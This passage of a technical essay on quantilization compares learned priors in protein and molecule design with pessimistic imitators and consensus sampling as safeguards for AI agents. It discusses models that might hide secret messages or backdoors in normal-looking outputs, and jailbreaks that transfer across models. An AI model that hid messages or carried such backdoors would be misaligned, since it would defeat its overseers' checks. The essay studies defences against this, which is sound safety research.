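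## Learned priors in protein and molecule design

Few of the reinforcement learning experiments measured errors in the imitator itself. Protein researchers have measured such errors more often, because they also select high-scoring candidates from a learned model. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so about 10¹³⁰ chains of length 100 are possible, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them.

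In offline model-based design, the designer has a fixed dataset of past designs with measured properties and can't run new experiments before choosing the final candidates. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field. In the simplest method, the designer trains a network, called the predictor here, to estimate the property from the design, and then changes a design step by step to raise the estimate. This can lead to designs unlike any in the dataset, for which the predictor is unreliable. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking, which is much the same as model exploitation.

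The usual protection is a generative prior, a second model trained on known proteins or molecules, which keeps the search among plausible candidates. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(design given property) ∝ p(design) × p(property given design).

The prior supplies the first factor on the right, and the predictor supplies the second. A generative prior is therefore an imitator of the products of evolution or of chemists' work, rather than of human decisions.

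### Conditioning as quantilization

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, introduced a method called CbAS that uses this formula directly. Let S be the event that a design's property is at least some threshold γ. CbAS aims to sample from

p(x | S) = p(x) × P(S | x) / P(S),

where p(x) is the prior probability of design x, P(S | x) is the predictor's probability that x meets the threshold, and P(S) is the average of that probability over designs drawn from the prior.

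If the predictor is completely certain, P(S | x) is 1 for designs above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The formula then describes a quantilizer with the prior as its base distribution and q = P(S). If the predictor is uncertain, the cut-off is gradual, but P(S | x) still can't exceed 1, so no design becomes more than 1/P(S) times as probable as it was under the prior. Taylor's bound holds relative to the prior and, as with imitators of humans, doesn't cover the prior's errors.

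A quantilizer's designer chooses q, whereas a CbAS designer chooses the threshold γ, which then determines q. To maximize a property, Brookes and colleagues set γ to the highest expected value that the predictor gives any design. If the predictor were completely certain, only the top-ranked design would qualify, and the prior would make no difference unless it gave that design zero probability.

The prior therefore has influence only because the predictor is uncertain. Suppose the predictor's errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for every design. The top-ranked design then has a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, and a design predicted to be two standard deviations worse has a 2.3% chance. CbAS will still produce the second design more often if it is more than 22 times as probable as the first under the prior. If the predictor is overconfident, the standard deviation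 it assigns to its errors is too small, and the prior has less influence when it is most needed.

### Reaching a rare event in rounds

Hardly any samples from the prior will meet such a high threshold, so CbAS raises the threshold gradually:

1. Train a generative model on the known designs. This is the prior, and a copy of it becomes the search model.
2. Draw a batch of designs from the search model and score them with the predictor.
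3. Set a temporary threshold at a chosen percentile of the batch's scores, without letting it fall from one round to the next.
4. Give each design a weight, which is its predicted chance of meeting the temporary threshold multiplied by its probability under the original prior and divided by its probability under the search model.
5. Retrain the search model on the weighted batch and go back to step 2.

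The published algorithm's default settings are a batch of 100 and the 90th percentile. If the predictor were certain and the search model learned perfectly from each batch, six rounds would reach the top millionth of the prior with 600 samples, whereas best-of-n would need about a million. Each further 2.3 nats of selection would take only 100 more samples, instead of ten times as many. Real search models learn imperfectly from 100 samples, but they still need far fewer samples than best-of-n. Rare errors in the prior therefore become as easy to reach as rare successes, provided that designs from the earlier rounds resemble those errors.

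The division in step 4 corrects for the search model's shift away from the prior during retraining. If the search model produces a design 50 times as often as the prior does, each copy gets a fiftieth of the weight. This prevents errors added in one round of selection and retraining from building up in later rounds. But the correction treats the original prior as accurate, so it doesn't remove the prior's own errors.

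DbAS, an earlier method from *Design by adaptive sampling* (Brookes and Listgarten, 2018), uses the same rising thresholds without the correction. Brookes and Listgarten assumed that the predictor was right on average, and argued that a fixed prior could needlessly restrict the search. That is sensible if the assumption holds, but without the correction, the weights from successive rounds multiply. In one round, a design with a 50% chance of meeting the threshold gets about three times the weight of a design with a 16% chance. After ten rounds at the same threshold, it gets nearly 100,000 times the weight. DbAS therefore drifts towards simply maximizing the predicted score, even if the threshold stops rising.

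### The fluorescence experiment

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on fluorescent proteins, using a dataset of sequences with measured brightness. They couldn't measure the brightness of new designs, so they fitted a Gaussian process to the data and treated its predictions as the true values. They then trained both the predictor and the prior on only 5,000 proteins, chosen at random from the dimmest fifth. The prior was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each sequence into a few numbers and rebuild the sequence from them.

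The experiments used three predictors, a single neural network and groups of 5 and 20 networks. All three were severely biased on the 27,404 brighter proteins left out of their training. CbAS and seven other methods were each run three times with each predictor and could consider up to 10,000 sequences per run.

The three methods that ignored the prior, including DbAS, found sequences that the predictor scored highly but that were dim according to the Gaussian process. CbAS reached the highest true brightness, and its designs with higher predicted brightness were generally brighter. In a simpler one-variable test, the predictions of a model trained on half the range kept rising where the true value fell towards zero. The most probable design under CbAS's formula had a higher true value than the design the predictor ranked first.

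These results are good evidence that a prior can limit the damage from a bad predictor, but they provide little evidence about errors in the prior. The Gaussian process gives a brightness to any sequence, including one that would never fold into a working protein, so the test had no separate way to catch unrealistic designs. Brookes and colleagues mention that some generative models behave pathologically, citing the image models that favoured house numbers. They report seeing no such behaviour, but their experiment could easily have missed it.

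They also point out that a prior can mark either the region where the predictor had training data or the designs that are realistic. They use it for the first purpose. With that choice, if the prior gives too much probability to designs unlike the training data, it does so where the predictor is least reliable. The prior's errors and the predictor's errors then tend to fall on the same candidates, as with shared blind spots.

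### Telling a bad prior from a bad predictor

A candidate can wrongly appear in the output because the predictor overrates it or the prior gives it too much probability. The formula multiplies the two factors, so a tenfold overstatement in either makes the candidate ten times as common relative to the others. The output alone doesn't show which factor was wrong.

*A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* discusses a likely example of each. In the first, other researchers had found sequences that a model predicted would fold into the intended structure with high probability, but the sequences were insoluble. The paper attributes this to the predictor's errors on improbable sequences. An accurate prior would have made such sequences rare in the output.

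The second example is the paper's own method, BayesDesign, which combines two models. ProteinMPNN, trained on a database of protein crystals, predicts a sequence for a given structure. ProtXLNet, trained on a general sequence database, estimates how probable a sequence is overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sequence folds into a given structure is proportional to the first model's probability divided by the second's. But the crystal database over-represents proteins that crystallize, so the two models differ on which sequences are common. The paper suggests that this mismatch is probably why BayesDesign's proteins were no more stable or specific than those from ProteinMPNN alone.

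This remains a hypothesis, and the error works in the opposite direction from the one in a quantilizer. The score divides by the sequence's overall probability, so if the prior gives a sequence a tenth of its proper probability, its score is ten times too high. A designer who maximizes that score will favour sequences whose probability the prior understates.

### Species bias in protein language models

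The most direct measurements of bias in a protein prior come from *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024). A protein language model learns to predict a protein's amino acids much as a text model predicts words. Ding and Steinhardt found that these models systematically assign higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explains 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

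Much of the bias arises because the databases contain far more sequences from some species than from others. Counting only a species' own sequences understates its advantage, because a model also learns about a species from its close relatives. Ding and Steinhardt therefore also counted relatives' sequences, giving less weight to relatives that diverged longer ago.

The model may be copying its database accurately, so ordinary tests on sequences held back from that database wouldn't reveal the bias. Similarly, if the imitator of restaurant owners were trained on a survey that mostly reached owners in one city, better training on the same survey would make the imitator match the survey more closely, but no more representative of owners elsewhere.

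Ding and Steinhardt also report that the bias can harm design, for example when the aim is a more heat-resistant protein. But this harm can come from losing good candidates rather than from selection concentrating the prior's errors. Suppose heat-loving organisms account for 10% of the natural versions of an enzyme but only 1% of the database, and that their versions resist heat best. A model that copies the database has an excess mass of 0.09, all of it on versions from ordinary organisms. If a designer keeps the most heat-resistant hundredth of its output, every design comes from the heat-loving group, and none of the excess remains. If the designer keeps the top tenth, 90% of the designs come from ordinary organisms, where an unbiased model would give none. But the model makes each of these only 1.1 times as likely as it should be, so the share of errors among the kept designs is about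 8%, slightly less than the 9% before selection.

The bias does more harm when designers rank sequences by likelihood, because the prior's error becomes part of the score and the ranking favours sequences that resemble those of well-represented species. Ding and Steinhardt say designers often rank this way, using likelihood as a proxy for fitness. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* also warns that such biases can undermine design guided by likelihood. The problem is milder in plain sampling. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a review, says that uneven databases tend to push generated sequences towards familiar motifs and taxa. Researchers commonly respond by adding sequences from environmental samples or giving them more weight.

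Viral proteins show a similar pattern. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that the internal representations of ESM models arrange sequences along a scale of "nativeness", with proteins from cells at one end, shuffled and random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. A sequence's position on the scale matches how well the models fill in its hidden amino acids. The scale is shorter in larger models, but not equally for all families of viruses. These models therefore treat real viral proteins as less typical than proteins from cells, though they don't confuse random sequences with natural ones.

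So far, the evidence on protein priors mostly shows that they give some real proteins too little probability. Much of the missing probability seems to go to proteins from well-studied species, which are also real. That is less worrying than probability going to ill-formed sentences, as in LeBrun and colleagues' study. However, random sequences are an easy test, because an optimized sequence can be just as useless and look much more natural.

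### High-scoring molecules that chemists wouldn't want

Work on small molecules provides more evidence about what happens under optimization, but it also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether optimizers exploit quirks of a particular predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe and reexamine the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

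For each of three datasets, Renz and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against a target protein. They trained two on one half of the data, with different random seeds, and the third on the other half. One of the first two guided the optimization, and the other two classifiers served as controls. If a molecule really was active, all three should have given it a high score. As three different optimizers raised the guiding score, the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues took this as a sign that the optimizers were exploiting biases in the guiding classifier and suggested stopping when the control scores no longer rose.

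Langevin and colleagues object that the classifiers already disagreed about ordinary molecules. They held back a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants, and scored these molecules with all three classifiers. For the molecules with the highest guiding scores, the guiding score and the score from the classifier trained on the other half differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, molecules with guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had control scores below 0.2. During optimization, the control scores never fell below the range expected from this existing disagreement. When Langevin and colleagues built new tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, the failure no longer appeared.

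The objection is convincing within its scope. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, and one had just 40 active ones, so the classifiers could be expected to disagree. Picking the top-scoring real molecules is enough to produce a gap, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But Langevin and colleagues accept that optimizers may still exploit biases, and they note that the molecules in the original study tended to be unstable, impossible to synthesize or made of very uncommon fragments. This is evidence of unrealistic candidates, but not all of it concerns a learned prior, because one of the three optimizers was a genetic algorithm that alters molecules directly.

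*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) gives a clearer case of a bad score. Optimizing only the docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein, produced greasy molecules that the paper calls unreasonable. The best molecules from three other generators scored only about 0.22 to 0.32 for drug-likeness, where 1 is the maximum, which the paper takes as a sign that they exploited the docking score too. One of these generators, RGFN, assembles molecules only from known building blocks and reactions, so its molecules should be possible to make, but that didn't prevent the exploitation. A prior that is right about one kind of realism, such as whether a molecule can be made, can still give no protection against other errors.

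Conversely, a good score can make up for an unsuitable prior, because selection removes the prior's errors if the score measures the quality that the prior gets wrong. The same paper added to the score a retrosynthesis program, which looks for a series of reactions that would produce a molecule. The optimizer could raise this part of the score even when the generator had been trained only on molecules for which the program had found no route.

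Adding a rule of thumb for how easy a molecule is to make takes less computation. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) found that this raised the share of makeable compounds among the top 100 candidates. It also found that generators that optimize depended less on their starting compounds than generators that only imitate, so a realistic starting set offers less protection once optimization begins. But a rule of thumb is another proxy, and the later journal version, *Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models*, reports that such rules can mislead when the search moves away from the kinds of molecules they were built for.

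Optimization can also damage the generator. *Confidence is the key* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator of peptides, short chains of amino acids, that can cross membranes. When a whole batch earned no reward for several steps in a row, training could push the generator towards chemically invalid molecules. A scoring rule that gave partial credit produced the fewest distinct valid molecules on average but the most that the predictor confidently classed as permeable. Many of the valid molecules produced under other rules had low scores. Valid molecules that score well for the wrong reason are much harder to catch than invalid ones, which software can detect and discard.

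### Conformal filtering

The confidence in that experiment came from conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples kept out of training to decide how far to trust a new prediction. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to whole batches of generated molecules. It can certify that a batch contains at least one hit, meaning a molecule with the desired property, without testing any of the new molecules. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of certifying a batch with no hits is at most a level α chosen in advance, however bad the predictor is, though a bad predictor makes certification rarer.

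For a single candidate, the method works roughly as follows. In an example with 99 old molecules known to lack the property, the predictor scores the new candidate above all of them. If the candidate came from the same distribution as the old molecules, an inactive candidate would rank first out of 100 only 1% of the time, so the p-value would be 0.01. But generated molecules come from a different distribution, so the method weights each molecule by a density ratio, its probability under the generator divided by its probability in the old data. If this ratio is 50 for the candidate and 1 for each old molecule, the p-value becomes 50/(50 + 99), or 0.34, which is far too high to certify the candidate at α = 0.05.

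For larger batches, the method tests the first molecule alone, then the first two, and so on, and returns the smallest group that passes. It adjusts the p-values so they never rise as the group grows. Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that testing many groups this way needs no further correction, because if a group has no hits, neither does any smaller group within it.

The density ratio has the same form as the overstatement ratio M(a)/H(a), with the generator in place of the imitator and the old data in place of people. Researchers must usually estimate it, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues say the method's success depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the candidate's ratio is really 50 but the estimate is 1, the candidate passes with a p-value of 0.01. The filter is therefore least reliable for molecules unlike any in the old data, because both probabilities are hard to estimate there.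 It also certifies only the property in question, so a certified molecule may still be toxic.

### What a laboratory can settle

A designer can make a protein and see whether it folds and whether it glows, but there is no equivalent test for an imitator of people. If the protein folds but is dim, the predictor was wrong. If it doesn't fold, the prior gave too much probability to an unrealistic sequence, whether or not the predictor was also wrong.

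Laboratory experiments don't measure the overstatement ratio, because a protein may fold well even though evolution has never produced it. This doesn't matter to the designer, who needs a protein to look natural only as a sign that it will work, and can test that directly. For a quantilizer, resemblance to human behaviour is a sign that an action is harmless, but testing that directly would mean taking the action and finding out what harm it does.

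Mistakes also matter much less in the laboratory. If 90% of the selected designs are useless and the designer makes 50 of them, the chance that at least one works is 99.5%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. An agent that carries out a single plan from a similar selection makes an error 90% of the time.

The independence assumption is optimistic, since heavily optimized designs tend to resemble one another and may all depend on the same mistake. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) prove that a generator that only maximizes its score puts all its probability on the top-scoring designs, which may be very few. Their method, DynAMO, penalizes KL divergence from the distribution of the existing dataset, with extra weight on the dataset's better designs. It also limits how far new designs can depart from real ones, as judged by a separate network. They report much more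 varied designs of comparable quality.

Kim and colleagues explain that a designer who can run more experiments should sometimes test uncertain designs, because the results improve the predictor, while a designer who can't should avoid them. An agent choosing among plans with possibly catastrophic consequences should also avoid uncertain options, even if it will make many more choices, because what it learned from a catastrophe wouldn't make up for the harm.

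The comparison between the two fields does not hold for safety. Evolution, unlike people, has no tendency to avoid harms that a score leaves out, and natural proteins include potent toxins and the working parts of viruses. A prior that matched nature perfectly would give all of these their natural probability, so its accuracy would not indicate how dangerous its output was. Current models give viral proteins low likelihood, which makes the models less faithful to nature but may also make them safer for some purposes.

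## Penalizing uncertain probabilities before selecting

A developer who can't check how often people would take an action can still avoid relying on the doubtful part of the imitator's estimate by replacing M(a) with a pessimistic probability L(a), a deliberately low estimate of how likely people are to take the action, and selecting from L. If L(a) is never above H(a), a quantilizer that gives each action at most L(a)/q also gives it at most H(a)/q, so Taylor's bound again holds relative to people.

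The simplest way to get L is to train several imitators, on different samples of the data or from different random starting weights, and take the lowest probability that any of them assigns to the action. In the table, three imitators of the people in the four-action example have fairly similar probabilities for every action except D, which people never take.

| Action (highest U first) | H | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 | Imitator 3 | Mean | Minimum |
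|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1.3% | 1% |
| B | 39% | 38% | 38% | 40% | 38.7% | 38% |
| A | 60% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 59% | 58% |

A 0.1-quantilizer working from the mean takes D 10% of the time, C 13% and B 77%. Working from the minimum, it takes C 10% of the time and B 90%, as it would working from H. But the minimum removes only errors that the imitators don't share. If all three gave D a probability of 1%, the minimum would also be 1%, and the quantilizer would again take D 10% of the time.

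Another way to get L is to average the logarithms of the estimates and subtract a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose three imitators of restaurant owners give fake reviews probabilities of 4%, 2% and 0.5%. The average logarithm corresponds to 1.6%, and the standard deviation is 1.06 nats. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.55%, and subtracting two gives 0.19%. The result can be lower than all three original estimates, which is useful when a developer has only a few imitators and all of their estimates might be too high.

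### Leaving probability unused

The minimums in the table add up to 97%. Rescaling them to 100% would raise C above its human probability and break the guarantee. The increase would be slight here, but if the imitators disagreed so much that the minimums added up to 2%, rescaling would multiply each by 50.

A developer can avoid rescaling by drawing actions from the imitators in turn, keeping each one with probability L(a) divided by the mean, and replacing each rejected draw with a blank. With the imitators in the table, 1,000 draws leave about 970 actions and 30 blanks. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by U, puts the blanks last, and picks at random from the top 100. The blanks don't affect the choice as long as at least 100 actions remain. If the minimums add up to only 2%, about 20 actions remain, so the agent picks one of them 20% of the time and otherwise must do nothing or ask a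 person.

### Doubting the probability or doubting the score

Researchers have applied pessimism to scores much more often than to the probabilities of a base distribution. MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning method that uses a learned model of its environment, replaces each predicted reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates how unsure the dynamics model is about the result of taking action a in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

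A similar penalty on U would do little about the competent plan to hand a task to a maximizer, because there may be little doubt about how well that plan will score. A pessimistic probability could remove the plan if at least one imitator correctly gives it almost no probability. If instead M equals H but U overrates some rare human action, a penalty on U can correct the error, while pessimism about M doesn't.

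The two remedies look more alike when an optimizer searches under a KL penalty of β per nat. Cutting M(a) to a tenth then has the same effect as subtracting 2.3β from U(a). But the size of the reduction in M(a) depends on uncertainty about what people would do, while the size of the reduction in U(a) depends on uncertainty about the score.

### The pessimistic Bayesian imitator

Cohen and colleagues recommend a base policy whose probabilities are provably low enough. It comes from a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, and it takes the minimum over hypotheses about the demonstrator instead of over trained networks. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator with a prior weight that Bayes' rule updates, as in Solomonoff induction. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' predictions by weight. The pessimistic one works as follows:

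1. Rank the models by current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.

Suppose four models have weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The third model is kept because its 15% is more than a tenth of the first three models' combined weight of 95%. The fourth is dropped because its 5% is less than a tenth of all four models' combined weight of 100%. If the three kept models give D probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0, while the ordinary weighted average is at least 1%.

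The guarantee assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator correctly. If that model's prior weight is w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops it. The minimum is then never higher than the demonstrator's true probability for any action at any time, so every policy within b nats of KL divergence from the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action.

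This also handles the hypotheses that let an inhuman policy use little of a KL limit. A model in which people become maximizers in 2030 slightly raises the average probability of inhuman actions, but it can't raise the minimum while the true model is in the set.

The guarantee requires a very small α. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The imitator then keeps models with a hundred-millionth of the leading models' weight, and any one of them can rule out an action.

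Whenever the kept models disagree, their minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. In the worst case, every minimum is zero and it always asks. The 2022 paper proves that the sum of the cubes of these asking probabilities over all steps is finite, so the probability must fall towards zero. The theorem would still allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, with which the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. The answers would at least supply useful human data in the situations where the models disagree.

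Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to assign a weight to every model in a class broad enough to include the true demonstrator, then find the lowest prediction among the models it keeps. If the class contains every computer program, no computer can calculate the weights. Cohen and colleagues therefore have no experiments on it, and they describe a practical approximation as an open question. They think an ensemble of networks may be progress toward one. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

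### Tested methods that penalize errors in the score

The best results for language models come from "caution", which Yu and colleagues propose for best-of-n. They train a smaller network to predict the activations of one layer of the reward model, using a language model's answers to grade-school maths questions as training data. The network's prediction error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar the answer is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score. The table gives each method's peak accuracy, followed by its accuracy with 512 samples.

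| Questions | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar-looking answer worked better than any method that used the reward model, even though the small network that measures familiarity had trained only on grade-school maths. The network partly detects format. In one example, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000, and adding caution moved it to first place. In another, adding caution dropped a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format to 996th.

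Caution penalizes errors in the reward, but it could miss common errors in an imitator. The small network is trained on the generator's own output, so if an imitator takes D 1% of the time, about 1% of the training examples are D, and the network may well treat D as familiar. It would probably treat an error that the imitator makes once in a million samples as unfamiliar, along with anything a person does that rarely.

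*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies pessimism through a chi-squared penalty on the distance between the new policy π and the base M. The best policy under this penalty is

π(a) = M(a) × max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Actions below the cut-off disappear, and the weight of the others rises in a straight line with their score. In practice, the method estimates λ from one batch of samples. It then draws a second batch and accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight.

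Under a chi-squared penalty the weight grows linearly with the score, which matters because under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If U is 1 for D and 0 for everything else, and M(D) is 10⁻⁹, a chi-squared penalty with β = 1/22,000 raises D's probability to only 0.002%. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 gives D the same probability, whereas the optimizer with a 10-nat KL limit chose D 52% of the time.

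The paper compares the chosen answer's true reward with that of a good reference policy. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model on samples from the base. If the base covers the reference policy well, the chi-squared method's shortfall is at most about ε, and no method can do better in general. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can only guarantee a shortfall of at most about ε^(2/3), which is larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a bound of 0.001 for the chi-squared method and 0.01 for best-of-n. The chi-squared guarantee also holds for any sufficiently large number of samples, so drawing more can't make the result worse than the guarantee. On grade-school maths, accuracy levelled off with the chi-squared method, but rose and then declined with best-of-n. Yu and colleagues object that the chi-squared method is too conservative, because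 it penalizes all unusual answers alike, and that for most models it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

All these quantities are relative to M, so the method does not protect against an imitator's errors. If M(D) were 1% in the example with β = 1/22,000, the optimal policy would take D every time.

### Tested methods that penalize errors in the generator

An older experiment in molecular design comes closer to using a pessimistic probability. In *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) searched for high-scoring molecules with a variational autoencoder. Its decoder turns a short list of numbers into a molecule, and it is unreliable for lists unlike any from its training. The researchers made many versions of the decoder by randomly switching off parts of the network, and measured how much the versions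 disagreed about the output. The search rejected any list for which the disagreement was higher than about 99% of the values on the training data.

The score measured greasiness, with deductions for molecules that are hard to make or contain large rings. One decoder wrote molecules as strings of characters, and many of the strings were invalid. When the search could range widely, the uncertainty limit raised the valid share of its output from 1% to 11%. With an even wider range, the limit raised the valid share from 1% to 5% and the best score from 10.3 to 27.6. The higher score isn't necessarily an improvement, since chemists seldom want a drug with a greasiness above about 5 on this scale. The limit keeps the search where the decoder works, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of what chemists want.

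A second decoder always produced valid molecules, so Notin and colleagues checked them with filters for unstable, reactive or otherwise undesirable compounds. Without the uncertainty limit, the ten best molecules had an average score of 17.0, but only 1% passed the filters. With the limit, the average was 6.0 and 89% passed. Restricting the search instead to points that were probable under the autoencoder's prior gave a pass rate of 82%, but the best molecule that passed scored 3.0, compared with 7.7 with the uncertainty limit. This is good evidence that disagreement identifies some of a generator's errors better than low probability does. However, the method rejects doubtful points outright instead of lowering their probability, and a molecule that passes the filters isn't necessarily one a chemist would propose.

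Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, work directly with the probabilities of several models. Their concern is that one of the models may be malicious and hide secret messages or security holes in outputs that look perfectly normal. The algorithm takes k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a random model and accepts it with probability

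(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, and it abstains after R rejections. With s = 1 and R = 1, it is the same as the procedure with blanks described above. In the four-action example with s = 2, the two lowest probabilities for D are both zero, so the algorithm never returns D. It accepts C 75% of the time.

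Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of bad outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. They also show that no algorithm can abstain less often without weakening this worst-case guarantee. Raising R makes the algorithm abstain less often but loosens the cap on each output's probability. For example, suppose the average of the s lowest probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.2. The algorithm then abstains 80% of the time with R = 1 and 11% of the time with R = 10, but the cap is about 4.5 times as high with R = 10.

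Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on an image generator with 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. They acknowledge that this was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their probabilities were identical, and the third put all its probability on a single image that the others would almost never produce.

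An agent that often abstains isn't much use, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) gives a variant that abstains less. It stores rejected outputs and, if every round fails, returns one of them half the time instead of abstaining. To choose which one, it shortlists the s outputs that came closest to acceptance and picks the one with the highest total probability under the k − s models that favour it most. For an imitator, this can bring back the error that taking the minimum removed. If k = 3, s = 2 and the only two draws are both D, an output that only one imitator ever proposes, the algorithm rejects D twice and then returns it half the time.

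Decoder uncertainty and consensus sampling address errors in the generator, while caution and the chi-squared penalty address errors in the reward. None of these experiments measured how often people would have produced the selected outputs.

### When the imitators agree and are wrong

Imitators trained on the same records can make the same error because each has already averaged over the possibilities the records leave open. In the earlier case, 1,000 unrecorded actions look equally plausible, but people take only ten of them. A calibrated imitator gives each action 0.001%. Fifty calibrated imitators all do the same, so the minimum across them is still 0.001% and doesn't rule out any of the 990 inhuman actions.

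The pessimistic Bayesian imitator handles this case differently because its hypotheses are more specific. Under one hypothesis, people take the first ten actions; under another, they take the next ten, and so on. Each of the 1,000 actions has zero probability under some hypothesis that the data can't rule out, so the imitator assigns zero to every action, and the agent asks for help instead. Taking the minimum over an ensemble of networks isn't enough to reproduce this, because the networks would have to be different complete explanations of the data, and a developer has no reason to expect that from ordinary training.

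Training each imitator on different people's records helps with errors caused by chance in sampling, but not with blind spots that all the records share. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models at once, which is a reason to doubt that separately built models fail independently. They expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model.

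### Confidence far from the demonstrations

Disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning only if it increases as inputs get further from the demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance of neural imitators collapses away from the demonstrations, and that ensembles didn't fully prevent this.

They tested how much this matters by training an agent on the door-opening task with a KL penalty towards different imitators. The imitators predicted the same average action in each situation and differed only in their variances. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the agent opened the door at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With the variance from a Gaussian process, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Setting a minimum variance for the networks didn't solve the problem. The result concerns learning speed and success, not safety, but it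 shows that standard uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong exactly where a pessimistic probability relies on them.

When the agent takes the minimum probability across imitators, the result depends on whether the falsely confident networks make the same guess. Suppose two imitators each predict a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their means are 0.4 apart. Summed over all actions, the minimums come to only 4.6%, so the agent mostly asks for help, which is inconvenient but safe. If the means coincide, the minimums add up to 100%, and the agent acts without asking for help, even though no demonstrator may ever have done what it does.

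A Gaussian process alone isn't a pessimistic imitator either. Far from the data, it spreads probability over many actions that people wouldn't take, and a pessimistic imitator would leave that probability unused.

### Losing good human ideas

Taking the minimum also removes things people really do. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a brilliant idea, and three imitators copy the frequencies in separate records of 10,000 demonstrations. Each record has a 63% chance of containing the idea, so the chance that all three do is 25%. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and the idea is excluded along with the inhuman plans. Imitators that generalize would do better, but they are likely to disagree about rare ideas.

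Even when all the imitators have learned an idea, the minimum of their probability estimates is biased downwards. If the logs of three estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the lowest is on average 0.85 nats too low, which makes it about 43% of the true probability. If the standard deviation is 3 nats, as it might be for a very rare plan, the lowest estimate is about 8% of the true probability. When the minimum understates the probability of high-scoring actions, a quantilizer has to fill more of its output with lower-scoring ones.

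Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, because a model that alone gives a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one. They compare the risk to that of a random number generator that looked like the best design available when it became a US standard, but turned out years later to contain a backdoor. The comparison is fair for a system that might do great harm, but someone choosing which molecule to synthesize next would lose too much by throwing away most of the best ideas.

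Long plans make the loss much worse. Suppose two imitators agree except that, at each of 500 tokens, each gives 1% of its probability to words the other would never use. The chance that a plan contains none of those words is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the minimums add up to 0.7%. A 0.001-quantilizer still has enough to choose from, but a 0.01-quantilizer would have to ask for help about a third of the time. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models overlapped very little even when their training methods were identical. They suggest using short or tightly specified outputs, or having large models give hints to one small, trusted model that writes the answer. The second method makes the output more uniform, but a quantilizer that used it would depend heavily on how the small model represents people.

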